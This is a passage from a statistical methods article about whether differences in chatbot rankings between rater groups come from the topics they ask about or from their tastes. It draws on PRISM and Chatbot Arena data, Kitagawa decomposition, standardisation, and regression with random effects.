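P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's strength − B's strength))

An adjustment that all models share cancels out when two models are compared, so the topic-by-model interaction is the extent to which the adjustments differ between models. In the earlier example, A beats B in 70% of comparisons on everyday prompts and 40% on controversial ones, so A's strength is 0.85 above B's on everyday prompts and 0.41 below it on controversial ones. A's adjustment for controversy is therefore 1.25 lower than B's. An evaluator can fit the statistical model with and without such adjustments and test whether they improve the fit by more than chance would.

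Comparing the rankings topic by topic without such a test will almost always seem to confirm the second link. A small error can swap two models of nearly equal strength, so some reordering would appear even if topic made no difference. Avelar Menendez and colleagues place one model above another only when a confidence interval for the difference in their strengths excludes zero. In an illustration with five older models, the estimated order changed with the length of the prompt, but for long prompts the data no longer supported a definite order among several of them. In their wider analysis of human votes, rankings varied substantially with the length and subject of the prompt, but many apparent differences in rank were indistinguishable from chance.

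PRISM's best evidence for the second link is the change in model rankings between conversation types described earlier. Zephyr-7b did better in conversations about controversial topics, and claude-2 did better in unguided ones. The models date from 2023, but the result still shows that the type of conversation can change how models rank even when the raters are the same.

The conversation types also have a practical advantage over the 22 topics. The balanced subset contains 35,320 comparisons, or about 168 for each pair of models. Splitting them by conversation type leaves about 56 per pair, enough to detect a large change in win rate, while splitting them by topic leaves about five, too few to detect any change. With a dataset of this size, an evaluator can instead compare each model with all the others combined, which gives roughly 100 comparisons per model and topic. These comparisons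 provide less information than their number suggests, because up to three of a model's comparisons can come from the same conversation.

### Refusals as a possible cause

One model could do better in a certain kind of conversation for many reasons, and refusals are an obvious candidate when the subject is controversial. Kirk and colleagues regressed the scores of 30,049 answers on features of their text. Answers with a stock refusal, such as an apology for being unable to engage, scored about 9 points lower than other answers with the same length and formatting (95% interval 7 to 11 points). Since PRISM counts scores within five points as a tie, a penalty of that size would on average turn a tie into a loss. If a model refuses mostly on controversial prompts, the penalty would lower its scores mainly on those prompts, producing a topic-by-model interaction.

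Something other than the refusal itself may explain the 9 points, because the regression did not control for which model answered, who rated the answer or what the prompt was. Models that refuse often may also be worse in other ways, and answers to the prompts that provoke refusals may score low whether or not the model refuses. All the text features together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, and Kirk and colleagues recommend that later work control for models, participants and conversations.

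Their figure on refusals is also weaker evidence than it looks. At least one model refused in 9% of conversations, and in 73% of those, participants chose a model that had not refused. But if one answer in four is a refusal, a person choosing at random avoids it 75% of the time. We would need the number of refusals in each conversation to tell whether the 73% reflects a strong dislike of refusals or no dislike at all.

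### Evidence from other collections

The comparison between PRISM and Chatbot Arena is weaker evidence for the second link than the conversation types are, although the order of the models changed strikingly. Kirk and colleagues took the 14 models that appear in both datasets and drew 80 comparisons for every pair from each dataset, so that each pair counted equally in both rankings. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. Across the draws, the gpt models ranked lower in PRISM than in Arena, while open models such as zephyr and pythia ranked higher. But the raters and their incentives differed as well as the topics, and PRISM's 50-word instruction may have hurt models that do well with long answers. The dates also differed, because too few Arena votes came from the month when PRISM was collected for a fair comparison.

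Model rankings also vary by subject in newer votes. Jung and colleagues analysed 135,634 Arena judgements from 2025 on 53 models. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics and grouped those into 53 broader ones. Rankings varied markedly between parts of the data, and the overall ranking concealed this variation. To check that the result did not depend on the number of topics, they repeated the procedure with between 100 and 600 narrow topics. For 86% of prompts, the different versions agreed on whether rankings in the prompt's topic departed strongly or only a little from the overall ranking.

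Jung and colleagues also found a less obvious way for prompts to affect a group's result. More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting. The models' answers to many of these barely differed, but voters still picked a winner 79% of the time, apparently more or less at random. Random votes pull a win rate towards 50%. If A beats B in 70% of comparisons on real questions and 50% on greetings, a group whose prompts are one-fifth greetings gives A a 66% win rate, while a group that sends no greetings gives it 70%. The first group would seem to have a weaker preference for A, though both groups judge real questions the same way.

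The ranking of models may change with subject partly because people want different qualities in answers to different questions. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer why voters had preferred the winning answer in 18,319 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On computing questions, the inferred reasons were mostly accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and rarely humour. On arts and humanities questions, humour, engagement and originality counted for more. The ranking also changed with the inferred reason. Google's PaLM 2 came sixth overall but fourteenth in comparisons where the reason was conciseness, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 in those comparisons. The models are old, and the reasons are GPT-4o's guesses, although people shown a sample of the comparisons chose the same reason as GPT-4o more than 70% of the time.

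*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) uses PRISM's conversations to compare the effects of topic and group directly, though it measures what models say rather than what people like. It examines how a user's conversation changes the advice that a model then gives, such as the salary it recommends. When two users had discussed different topics, the salaries that the Gemma model recommended to them differed by about $1,680 on average, whether or not they belonged to the same demographic group. When they had discussed the same topic, the difference was $1,483 for users from the same group and $1,508 for users from different groups. Topic mattered more than group in every model and subject tested. For legal advice, the effect of a topic also varied from model to model, but this interaction could change a win rate only if raters noticed and cared about the differences in the answers.

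### How large a gap could topics produce?

Once both links hold, a short calculation limits how much of a gap they can explain. Write p₁ and p₂ for a topic's share of the prompts in group 1 and group 2, and w for A's win rate over B on that topic. If the two groups judge alike within each topic, the whole difference between them is

composition part = sum over topics of (p₁ − p₂) × w

The distance between two topic mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

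distance = ½ × sum over topics of |p₁ − p₂|

This is the share of one group's prompts that would have to change topic for its mix to match the other's. Moving a prompt from one topic to another changes A's chance of winning by, at most, the gap between its best topic and its worst. So, ignoring the sign,

composition part ≤ distance × (highest topic win rate − lowest topic win rate)

In the example where two groups have identical tastes, controversial prompts make up 80% of one group's mix and 20% of the other's. The distance between the mixes is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. A's win rates are 70% and 40%, a range of 0.3. The bound is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18 points, which is the whole gap.

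With two topics, the bound is always exact. With more, it usually overstates the composition part, because the topics that one group asks about more than the other need not be those with the highest and lowest win rates. Suppose that 40% of group 1's prompts are about travel, 30% about recipes and 30% about programming, while 30% of group 2's are about travel, 40% about recipes and 30% about programming. A wins 60% of comparisons on travel, 58% on recipes and 30% on programming. The bound is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 points, but the actual composition part is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 points, because both groups ask about programming equally often.

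When the groups judge differently within topics, the bound can be calculated from either of two sets of win rates. The cautious choice is to calculate both bounds and keep the larger.

The bound is also useful when a reader knows only the range of A's win rates across topics or only the distance between the two groups' topic mixes. If group 1 gives A a win rate 10 points higher than group 2 does, and A's win rate varies by no more than 20 points between topics, then topics can explain the whole gap only if the mixes are at least 0.5 apart. Few pairs of groups are likely to differ that much when both follow the same instructions. Among the Brazilian health questions, for example, the share about symptoms was 6.7 percentage points higher for older users. If no other kind of health question had a higher share among older users, the distance would be 0.067. Even with a range of 30 points, the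 composition part among health questions could then be no more than 2 points.

Small samples make both factors in the bound too large. If two groups have the same interests, spread evenly over 22 topics, and each writes 100 prompts, their topic mixes will differ by about 0.26 by chance alone. With 1,000 prompts each, they will differ by about 0.08. Chance also widens the range of win rates. If A and B are equally good on all 22 topics and each topic has 50 comparisons, the win rates on the best and worst topics will still typically differ by about 27 points. Multiplying 0.26 by 27 gives a bound of about 7 points, even though the composition part is zero. A small bound is therefore good evidence against topics as the explanation, but a large one may only reflect small samples.

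To see how much of the distance is due to chance, an evaluator can shuffle the group labels among participants a few hundred times, keeping each participant's prompts together, and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is no larger than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence in the data that the groups ask about different things.

The calculation assumes that prompts within a topic are interchangeable, but often they are not. PRISM's health topic includes questions about running shoes, arthritis and botox. Suppose health makes up 10% of the prompts in both an older and a younger group. The older group's health prompts are all about symptoms, where A wins 30% of comparisons, and the younger group's are all about fitness, where A wins 60%. If the groups' other prompts are alike, their topic mixes are identical and the bound is zero, but the difference within health still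 produces a 3-point gap in A's overall win rate.

Prompts without a topic raise the same problem on a larger scale. If 30% of each group's prompts are unassigned, as in PRISM, and the analyst treats them as one more topic, they add nothing to the distance. But the two groups' unassigned prompts could have no topics in common, which would make the true distance up to 0.3 greater. With a range of 30 points, composition could then explain up to 9 more points of the group difference.

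Finer topics reduce this problem but leave fewer ratings in each. Jung and colleagues faced this tradeoff when they chose 400 topics, because adding topics made each one more specific but made it harder to tell two models apart within a topic. An evaluator can calculate the bound at several levels of detail and compare the distance with the shuffled distance at each level. If the excess over the shuffled distance keeps growing as the topics get finer, the broad topics were hiding differences in what the groups asked.

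## Comparing groups within topics and on a common topic mix

If topics could explain a gap between two groups, the evaluator can compare the groups within each topic, then combine the results as if both groups had asked about the same mix of topics. Demographers call the second step standardisation. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces an early case to a debate at the Statistical Society of London in the winter of 1843–44. Edwin Chadwick had proposed judging the health of districts by their average age at death. The actuary Neison replied that no two districts had the same mix of ages among the living. He calculated what each district's average age at death would have been if its population had the same mix of ages as the metropolis. In a chatbot evaluation, topics correspond to ages and win rates to death rates.

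### Calculating a standardised win rate

The evaluator first chooses strata, or kinds of prompt, and then compares the groups within each one. The evaluator should choose them using only the opening prompts, before anyone looks at the ratings. Sorting by later messages can remove some of the difference between models that the evaluator wants to measure. For example, if model A loses mainly because it refuses to answer, comparing the groups separately on conversations with and without refusals would hide that weakness.

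Next, the evaluator calculates A's win rate over B in every stratum for each group, counting a tie as half a win. Each group's standardised win rate is then the average of these win rates, weighted by one topic mix that is the same for all groups:

standardised win rate = sum over topics of (topic's share of the chosen mix × group's win rate on the topic)

To rank many models, the evaluator can compute standardised win rates for every pair and use them as input to the usual ranking method.

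The evaluator can measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many samples drawn from the real one. For each sample, the evaluator draws participants at random from each group, allowing repeats, and keeps all of a participant's conversations together. The middle 95% of the results give an interval. Drawing individual comparisons instead would make the interval too narrow, because one opening prompt in PRISM yields up to six comparisons from the same person's four scores.

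Kirk and colleagues resampled whole participants in this way to see how much PRISM's ranking depends on who takes part, drawing 1,000 samples of 100 people. The samples varied so much that collective preference was spread fairly evenly over the top 10 models. Many rater groups in PRISM have about 100 members or fewer, so their rankings would be unstable even without a split by topic.

### The Kitagawa decomposition

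In the earlier example of controversial and everyday prompts, the groups had identical tastes. Now suppose that group 2 likes A somewhat better than group 1 does on controversial prompts, while the groups still agree on everyday ones.

| | Controversial: share of prompts | Controversial: A's win rate | Everyday: share of prompts | Everyday: A's win rate | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
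| Group 1 | 80% | 35% | 20% | 70% | 42% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 45% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

The as-used difference is 23 percentage points. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a gap into two parts that add up to it exactly. If p₁ and p₂ are a topic's shares in the two groups, and w₁ and w₂ are A's win rates on it, then

composition part = sum over topics of (p₂ − p₁) × (w₁ + w₂) / 2

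preference part = sum over topics of (w₂ − w₁) × (p₁ + p₂) / 2

For each topic, the composition part multiplies the difference in the groups' topic shares by the average of their win rates, and the preference part multiplies the difference in their win rates by the average of their topic shares. Adding the two parts cancels the mixed products p₂w₁ and p₁w₂ and leaves p₂w₂ − p₁w₁. Summing this over all topics gives the as-used difference.

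In the example, A's average win rate is 40% on controversial prompts and 70% on everyday ones, so the composition part is −0.6 × 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 18 points. Each kind of prompt has an average share of 50%, so the preference part is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5 points. Most of the 23-point gap therefore comes from what the groups asked.

Economists use the same arithmetic. *Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026) splits the change in average log wages into a part due to changes in the demographic make-up of the workforce and a part due to changes in wages within types of worker.

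Other versions of the method give different numbers for the same data. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes a one-sided version, which changes the composition first with the rates held fixed, then changes the rates at the new composition. Starting from group 1, this version attributes 21 points to composition and 2 to preference; starting from group 2, it attributes 15 and 8.

A three-part version uses group 1 as the baseline for both parts, which gives 21 for composition and 8 for preference, and adds an interaction term of −6 to bring the total to 23. Kitagawa's two-part version splits the −6 equally between composition and preference, giving 18 and 5. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses the three-part version for its main results and the two-part version as a check, and finds a consistent pattern. The two-part version seems the better default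 for rater groups because it treats the groups alike, and neither group is a natural baseline.

The composition part is meaningful only as a total. In the calculation above, controversial prompts contribute −24 points and everyday prompts 42. If we measure win rates from 50% instead of 0%, the contributions become 6 and 12. The total is 18 both times because the differences in share add up to zero. It would therefore be misleading to report that everyday prompts account for 42 points of the gap, since that figure depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

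If an unrecorded trait affects both what people ask and what they like, the two parts still add up to 23, but the preference part may not measure a difference in taste.

### Why the topic mix must be reported

The evaluator could also use the topic mix of one of the groups for both.

| Topic mix (controversial / everyday) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own mix | 42% | 65% | 23 points |
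| Group 1's mix (80 / 20) | 42% | 50% | 8 points |
| Average of the two mixes (50 / 50) | 52.5% | 57.5% | 5 points |
| Group 2's mix (20 / 80) | 63% | 65% | 2 points |

The same ratings give a standardised gap of 8 points on group 1's mix and 2 points on group 2's. The groups disagree by 10 points on controversial prompts and not at all on everyday ones, so the gap is 10 points times the share of controversial prompts. The choice of mix also affects which model seems to win. Both groups prefer A by a wide margin on group 2's mix, but on group 1's mix, group 1 prefers B and group 2 is evenly divided. A reader who sees only "a gap of 2 points after adjusting for topic" can't tell whether the groups have similar tastes or whether the analyst gave little weight to the prompts on which they differ.

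*Causal Machine Learning for Moderation Effects* (2024) compares two possible targets, the distribution of one group and that of the whole population studied. They give the same answer if the groups' distributions are alike. The whole sample's mix depends on how many people the evaluator recruited from each group. If group 1 had written three times as many prompts as group 2, controversial prompts would make up 65% of the total and the standardised gap would be 6.5 points. The average of the two groups' mixes doesn't depend on recruitment numbers, and the standardised gap on that average always equals Kitagawa's preference part. A company that records what its customers ask could use their topic mix instead.

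With more than two groups, the evaluator should choose one topic mix for all of them. If young and middle-aged, middle-aged and old, and young and old raters are compared in separate Kitagawa splits, each split uses a different average mix, so the preference parts of the first two may not add up to that of the third. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* provides methods for any number of populations.

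A small standardised gap can also hide large disagreements. Suppose group 2 rated A 10 points higher than group 1 on controversial prompts and 10 points lower on everyday ones. The gap would be 6 points on group 1's mix and −6 on group 2's, and the preference part would be zero. An evaluator should therefore publish the gap within each stratum that has enough ratings, along with the standardised figure.

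### What PRISM held equal

PRISM's balanced subset uses selection, rather than the weighting used in standardisation, to give groups the same mix of conversation types. Any group drawn from it has one third of each type. To do this, Kirk and colleagues left out 16% of the conversations, including all those of 150 people who had talked to the models. The rankings from all conversations and from the balanced subset agreed closely, which suggests that unequal numbers of each type had little effect on the overall order, but this check does not cover differences between groups.

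Balancing conversation types doesn't make the groups' topics alike. Kirk and colleagues found 73 significant links between demographic groups and topics in regressions that already controlled for conversation type. So when a model moves several places in a regional ranking based on the balanced subset, topic differences within each conversation type could still explain the move.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports further differences in PRISM, on attributes those regressions did not include. Unmarried participants and those with some familiarity with chatbots raised job search significantly more often than others. Each comparison considers only one attribute, and unmarried people are often young, so marital status itself may matter little.

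In an appendix, Kirk and colleagues also compared men and women within topics. For each combination of topic and model, they subtracted women's mean score from men's. They cite such differences as easing some of the concern that topics confound the comparison of groups. But they warn that many of the combinations have few participants, even though they chose gender because it gives the largest demographic division.

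Each cell, meaning one model on one topic, has few ratings. PRISM has about 30,000 ratings of answers to opening prompts, and about 70% of the prompts have a topic. With 22 topics and 21 models, an average cell holds roughly 45 ratings, or 23 from each gender. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between the men's and women's means in such a cell has a standard error of about 9 points. Gaps of 10 points would then be common even if men and women had identical tastes, and cells for the smallest topics would be noisier.

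The table also uses mean scores, so any difference in how generously men and women use the slider would appear in every cell. It doesn't standardise the comparison by combining the cells on a common topic mix. It is a sensible way to look for large differences in taste, but it can't establish how much of a gap between men's and women's rankings comes from their topics.

### How quickly the comparisons run out

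Paired comparisons remove the effect of generous scoring, but they divide the data even further. PRISM's balanced subset has about 168 comparisons for each pair of models, from about 158 people. Splitting these across 22 topics and two groups of equal size leaves an average of 3.8 comparisons per cell, or about 2.7 after removing prompts without a topic. With four comparisons and no ties, a win rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

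Some cells will be empty. The smallest topic, wars around the world, makes up about 1% of prompts, so for a typical pair of models each group would average less than one comparison on it and would have none about four times in ten. The analyst then can't calculate the standardised win rate without dropping the topic or merging it with another. These gaps tend to occur where they matter most, because when the two groups' shares of a topic differ greatly, at least one group seldom raises it.

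A standardised win rate averages over the cells, so it is less noisy than the win rate in any one cell, but it can still be much noisier than the raw win rate. Suppose that each group in the example has 84 comparisons, half of PRISM's average for a pair. Group 1 then has about 67 on controversial prompts and 17 on everyday ones. Its raw win rate of 42% has a standard error of about 5 points. On group 2's mix, its win rate depends mostly on the 17 everyday comparisons, so the standard error rises to 9 points.

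The same calculation gives the 5-point preference part a 95% margin of about 18 points, treating the comparisons as independent and the topic shares as known. The 23-point gap has a margin of about 15 points. With this much data, an evaluator could be fairly confident that the groups use chatbots differently but could not tell whether their preferences differ within topics. Reducing the preference part's margin to 5 points would require roughly 1,100 comparisons of this one pair of models from each group, even with only two strata.

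Newer evaluations have many more participants, but they also cover many models. In Petrova and colleagues' study, each demographic group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The 28 models form 378 pairs, so each group supplied an average of only five to seven comparisons per pair, before any division by topic.

Participants in that study chose their own topic. The published ranking weights age, ethnic and political groups to match the census, but its statistical model has no term for topic. Census weighting corrects the overall ranking when the study recruited too many or too few people from a group. It doesn't adjust for differences between older and younger people's prompts, so topics could still explain part of the difference between age groups.

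Petrova and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, label every conversation by subject. Health was the most common at 12.9%, followed by sports at 8.8%. These labels would allow a first comparison of age groups within broad subjects. However, GPT-4.1 read whole conversations, and new labels based only on opening prompts would be safer.

### How strata fail

Even with plenty of data, the strata may be too coarse. Keiding and Clayton recount an example that the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard published in 1882. Of the Danish doctors he studied, 341 died between 1815 and 1870, compared with 301 expected at the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But about four fifths of the doctors' years at risk were in Copenhagen or provincial towns, where people died younger. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the towns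 and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and the doctors looked healthy.

Topics can hide differences in the same way. The prompts in PRISM's abortion topic include a call for a ban on the grounds that abortion kills a baby, a claim that abortion is a right, and neutral requests for the arguments on each side. Those in its immigration topic include a demand to keep migrants out and a request for help arguing that immigration is good.

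Prompt differences that the strata don't capture can end up in the preference part. In the earlier example of health prompts about symptoms and fitness, the whole 3-point gap would count as preference.

Westergaard advised dividing the material until further division no longer changes the result. An evaluator can do this by standardising on conversation types, then on broad topics, then on narrower ones. If the preference part keeps shrinking, the broad topics were probably hiding differences in what the groups asked. With data on PRISM's scale, though, noise will usually obscure the trend before it levels off. A stable result is also a less reliable sign than Westergaard thought. In the invented case where closely following politics affected both what older people asked and which model they liked, dividing political prompts into narrower subjects might not have removed the false difference.

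Unassigned prompts are a separate problem. Treating them as one stratum assumes that the two groups' unassigned prompts are alike. Leaving them out changes the question, because the result then covers only the 70% or so of prompts that fit a topic. Forcing each one into the nearest topic makes the topics less uniform. It seems better to report them separately. If they make up 30% of each group's prompts and A's win rate on them differs by 10 points between the groups, they account for 3 points of the as-used difference, and the analyst can't tell how much of that comes from what the groups asked and how much from what they prefer.

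It is harder for a reader to detect that an analyst chose the strata after seeing the ratings. If two groups don't really differ on any of 22 topics and the tests are independent, an analyst who tests each topic at the 5% level has about a two in three chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. Merging topics after seeing the win rates can similarly make the preference part larger or smaller.

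*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) shows how this can happen with rater groups. It first fitted a model linking people's stated values to their demographic attributes and merged the categories that didn't matter into "other", then ran ordinary regressions on the remaining categories. The paper rightly calls these regressions exploratory. The categories were kept because they predicted the outcome in the same data, so the usual significance tests in the second step would be too favourable. Choosing strata from the prompts alone avoids the problem. An evaluator who needs the ratings to choose strata can use half of the participants for that and calculate the gap from the other half.

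### Using fewer strata or pooling the data

Merging topics is the simplest remedy for small cells. With PRISM's three conversation types instead of 22 topics, each of two equal groups would have about 28 comparisons per pair and type. However, any difference between the groups' topics within a merged stratum then counts as a difference in preference. In the example, merging controversial and everyday prompts would attribute all 23 points to preference. Merging does the least harm when the models' relative performance is likely to be similar across the merged topics, such as recipes and travel.

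Pooling each model's rivals keeps the topics separate. In PRISM, this gives each group about 50 comparisons per model and topic. Pooling works there because PRISM drew the models at random, so both groups compared each model with roughly the same set of rivals. Petrova and colleagues instead used an algorithm that chose uncertain match-ups, and ran it separately for each demographic group. A model's rivals could therefore differ between groups, so an analyst would need a ranking method that accounts for each opponent's strength.

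Indirect standardisation needs even less data. The analyst calculates the win rate each group would have if its win rate on each topic matched that of all raters combined. From each group, this requires only the topic mix and overall win rate. If the two groups in the example are equally large, A's combined win rate is 37% on controversial prompts and 70% on everyday ones. The expected win rates are then 43.6% for group 1 and 63.4% for group 2. Group 1's actual win rate is 1.6 points lower than expected and group 2's is 1.6 points higher, so topics leave 3.2 points of the gap unexplained.

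That is less than the 5-point preference part because group 1 supplied most of the ratings on controversial prompts, so the standard it is compared with largely reflects its own tastes. Keiding and Clayton add that the statistician Udny Yule found serious faults in using the method to compare several populations. Each group's result is based on its own topic mix, so the results are not directly comparable with each other. The method is still useful as a first check when most cells are nearly empty.

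Partial pooling moves each cell's win rate towards an average, and moves it further when the cell has fewer ratings. This makes the estimates less noisy, but the choice of average affects the result. Suppose the analyst moves each win rate in the example halfway towards its group's overall win rate. Group 1's rates become 38.5% and 56%, and group 2's become 55% and 67.5%. The overall gap is still 23 points, but the preference part rises from 5 to 14 because pooling has weakened the effect of topic. If each rate instead moves halfway towards the combined rate for its topic, the preference part falls to 2.5 points because pooling has weakened the difference between the groups. Evaluators who use pooling should therefore report which average they chose and repeat the analysis with a different one.

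Petrova and colleagues partially pool their demographic groups in a multilevel model that adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. This assumes, for example, that being over 55 affects Democrats' preferences in the same way as Republicans'. They tested the assumption on the frequency of ties. Depending on the pair of attributes, between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates came from particular combinations, though some of the British combinations had few enough comparisons for chance to inflate the figure. They kept the simpler model partly because the median combination of age, ethnicity and politics had only 105 comparisons. Dividing those among 20 topics would leave about five per topic for all 28 chatbots together.

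## Regression and weighting, and when no adjustment can work

Standardisation runs short of data because it needs a separate win rate for every pair of models, on every topic, in every group. With PRISM's 21 models and 22 topics, two groups would need 9,240 of them. A regression gets by with far fewer numbers. It assumes that each model has a base strength, which the rater's group and the prompt's topic can raise or lower:

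log-odds that A beats B = (A's base strength − B's base strength) + (group's adjustment for A − group's adjustment for B) + (topic's adjustment for A − topic's adjustment for B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, so zero means an even contest. This model adds adjustments for rater group to the Bradley-Terry model with topic adjustments from the earlier test. These group-by-model terms describe how the groups differ when topic is held equal.

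Only differences in strength affect which model wins, so the analyst sets one model, one group and one topic to zero and estimates everything else relative to them. For PRISM with two groups, this leaves 460 numbers to estimate: 20 base strengths, 20 group adjustments and 420 topic adjustments. After removing prompts without a topic, the balanced subset has more than 50 comparisons for each number, while standardisation had fewer than three per cell.

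In the example where two groups have identical tastes but group 1 asks mostly controversial questions, A wins 46% of comparisons in group 1 and 64% in group 2. In a regression without topic terms, group 2 would appear to favour A more than group 1 does, by 0.74 on the log-odds scale. Adding the topic-by-model terms reduces this group difference to zero, because the gap comes from A being weaker against B on controversial prompts than on other prompts, by 1.25 on the same scale.

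### Controlling for topic without adjusting the ranking

A regression can "control for topic" and still leave the ranking of models unadjusted. Suppose an analyst predicts PRISM's slider score and includes topic as a main effect. The topic coefficient shifts every model's expected score by the same amount. This helps if some topics get low scores whichever model answers, but the ranking depends on the gaps between models. Because PRISM drew its models at random, adding topic leaves those gaps the same on average. In a regression on paired comparisons, a topic main effect cancels completely.

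The same is true of the fixed effects for participants and conversations that Kirk and colleagues recommend for later work. These effects shift all the scores in a conversation by the same amount, so the topic-by-model terms are still needed.

The exception is an analysis of a single pair of models where the outcome is whether A wins. A topic coefficient then describes the gap between A and B, so it is already a topic-by-model term. A reader therefore needs to know which outcome was modeled to judge whether a topic control did anything.

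The change in the group coefficient when topic is added to the regression is also an unreliable measure of how much topic matters. On the log-odds scale, the coefficient can change even if both groups have the same topic mix. Suppose each group writes half its prompts on each of two topics. A wins 88% of comparisons on the first topic and 12% on the second in group 1, and 95% and 27% in group 2. On both topics, A's log-odds are one unit higher in group 2, so the coefficient is 1 when the regression includes topic. Without topic, the coefficient depends only on the overall win rates, 50% and 61%, and is 0.45. Topic mix explains none of this 11-point gap, because it is the same in both groups. A safer method is to use the regression to predict each group's win rate on each topic, average the predictions over a common topic mix, and compare those averages.

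### What a three-way term means

The regression so far has no three-way term for group, topic and model, so its estimate of a group's extra liking for a model is the same on every topic.

In the example used for the Kitagawa decomposition, group 2 likes A more than group 1 does on controversial prompts (45% against 35%) and equally on everyday ones. A regression without the three-way term uses a single coefficient for both differences. If the groups supply equally many comparisons, that coefficient is about 0.22, which amounts to about 5 points on either kind of prompt. The regression would wrongly show group 2 liking A slightly more than group 1 does on everyday prompts, and would show only about half of the real difference on controversial prompts.

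That compromise also implicitly sets a mix of topics. The regression gives more weight to topics on which both groups have many comparisons, because it estimates the difference between the groups most precisely there. Nobody chose those weights to represent what people ask, and they would change if the evaluator recruited different numbers of people.

For PRISM, comparing two groups would require another 420 three-way terms. An evaluator with that little data could include them for the three conversation types only, or treat them as random effects, which pulls poorly measured terms towards zero. A regression that omits them can still be useful, but its "difference in taste" is an average over topics, and the groups may not differ by that amount on any single topic.

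### Why raters and prompts both need random effects

One person's votes tend to resemble each other. Someone who dislikes long answers will keep voting against a wordy model, so thirty votes from that person are weaker evidence about their group than one vote from each of thirty members. Votes on the same prompt also resemble each other, because some prompts suit a model better than others, even within a topic.

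A random effect gives each rater or prompt its own adjustment and estimates how widely those adjustments vary. In a paired comparison, the adjustments have to be specific to each model, because a rater's general generosity cancels, just as a topic main effect does. The regression therefore needs terms for how much each rater likes each model and how well each prompt suits each model.

Suppose 50 older people each compare A with B on the same 20 prompts. If the 1,000 votes are treated as independent, A's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But if individual raters' win rates for A have a standard deviation of 20 points, the random choice of raters contributes an error of 2.8 points. If A's win rate varies as much between prompts, the random choice of prompts contributes another 4.5 points. Combined, these give a standard error of about 5.5 points, more than three times the estimate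 that assumes independence. Much of the error from the choice of prompts cancels in a comparison with another group that rates the same 20 prompts, but none of it cancels if each group writes its own.

In PRISM, almost every prompt has only one rater. If A does unusually well on a prompt, the regression cannot separate how well the prompt suits A from how much this person happens to like A's answers to such prompts. That would require several people to rate the same text.

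In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed data of this kind. Their 252 raters, in the United States and India, judged the safety of 1,340 conversations with a chatbot, with between 60 and 104 raters for each conversation. Other people had written the conversations, under instructions to provoke unsafe answers. Raters gave an overall verdict of safe, unsure or unsafe.

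Homan and colleagues used Bayesian multilevel models, which are regressions with random effects that also include prior assumptions about the likely size of each effect. The simplest model, whose only predictors were random effects for each rater and each conversation, explained 59% of the variation in the ratings. Adding race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%. A rater's own effect already includes whatever their age or ethnicity contributes, so the small increase doesn't mean the attributes are irrelevant. The attributes and the phase together accounted for 28% of the variation.

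The phase of data collection had the largest effect. The third phase used 350 new conversations and only raters from the United States, so a difference between phases could come from the conversations or the raters, a problem similar to the one with PRISM. Comparisons between groups within a phase are much less affected by this problem because their members judged many of the same conversations.

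Race or ethnicity alone made no clear difference for most groups, but it did in combination with other attributes. East Asian women, for example, were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. The sample had only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined, so this estimate could easily change with different raters. Another version of the regression let the effect of a conversation's severity differ by ethnicity and by individual rater. Indigenous and South Asian raters reacted most strongly to severe content, though only ten raters were Indigenous. The equivalent in a chatbot ranking would be the three-way term.

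Even with 104 raters, differences between groups are uncertain for a single conversation. In one, the user mentions looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the exchange unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The 95% margin of error on that 34-point gap is about 27 points. The raters also judged only the safety of one chatbot's replies, so the method is more likely than the findings to apply to rankings.

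### Weighting prompts by how likely a person was to write them

Weighting is an alternative to modelling how topics affect each chatbot. It gives more influence to the kinds of prompts a person rarely writes, so that the data look as if prompts had been assigned at random.

Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, developed the method for a related problem. They study people who choose from a set of options, such as hotels on a website, when the options they see depend on what they like. Suppose a quarter of the population are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat a quarter of the time, and the rest are dog people, who pick the dog three quarters of the time. Nobody in either group wants a fish. Cat people usually see a cat and a dog, while dog people usually see a cat, a dog and a fish. In the resulting data, people choose the dog 50% of the time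 when there is no fish and 70% of the time when there is one. The fish doesn't affect anyone's choice, but it appears to make dogs more attractive because dog people see it more often. If the sets were assigned at random, people would choose the dog 62.5% of the time with or without the fish.

Tomlinson and colleagues call this choice set confounding. To remove it, they estimate the probability that a person with given recorded traits would see a given set, then weight each choice by the inverse of that probability. They prove that, on average, fitting a model to the weighted data is equivalent to fitting it to data in which everyone saw random sets. The proof needs two assumptions:

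- **Ignorability:** among people with the same recorded traits, the set a person sees doesn't depend on anything else about them.
- **Positivity:** everyone has some chance of seeing every set in the data.

In a chatbot evaluation, the options correspond to the models, which PRISM already drew at random. What depends on the person is the prompt, so the same idea suggests weighting each comparison by

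weight = topic's share of the chosen mix / chance that a person with these traits writes about the topic

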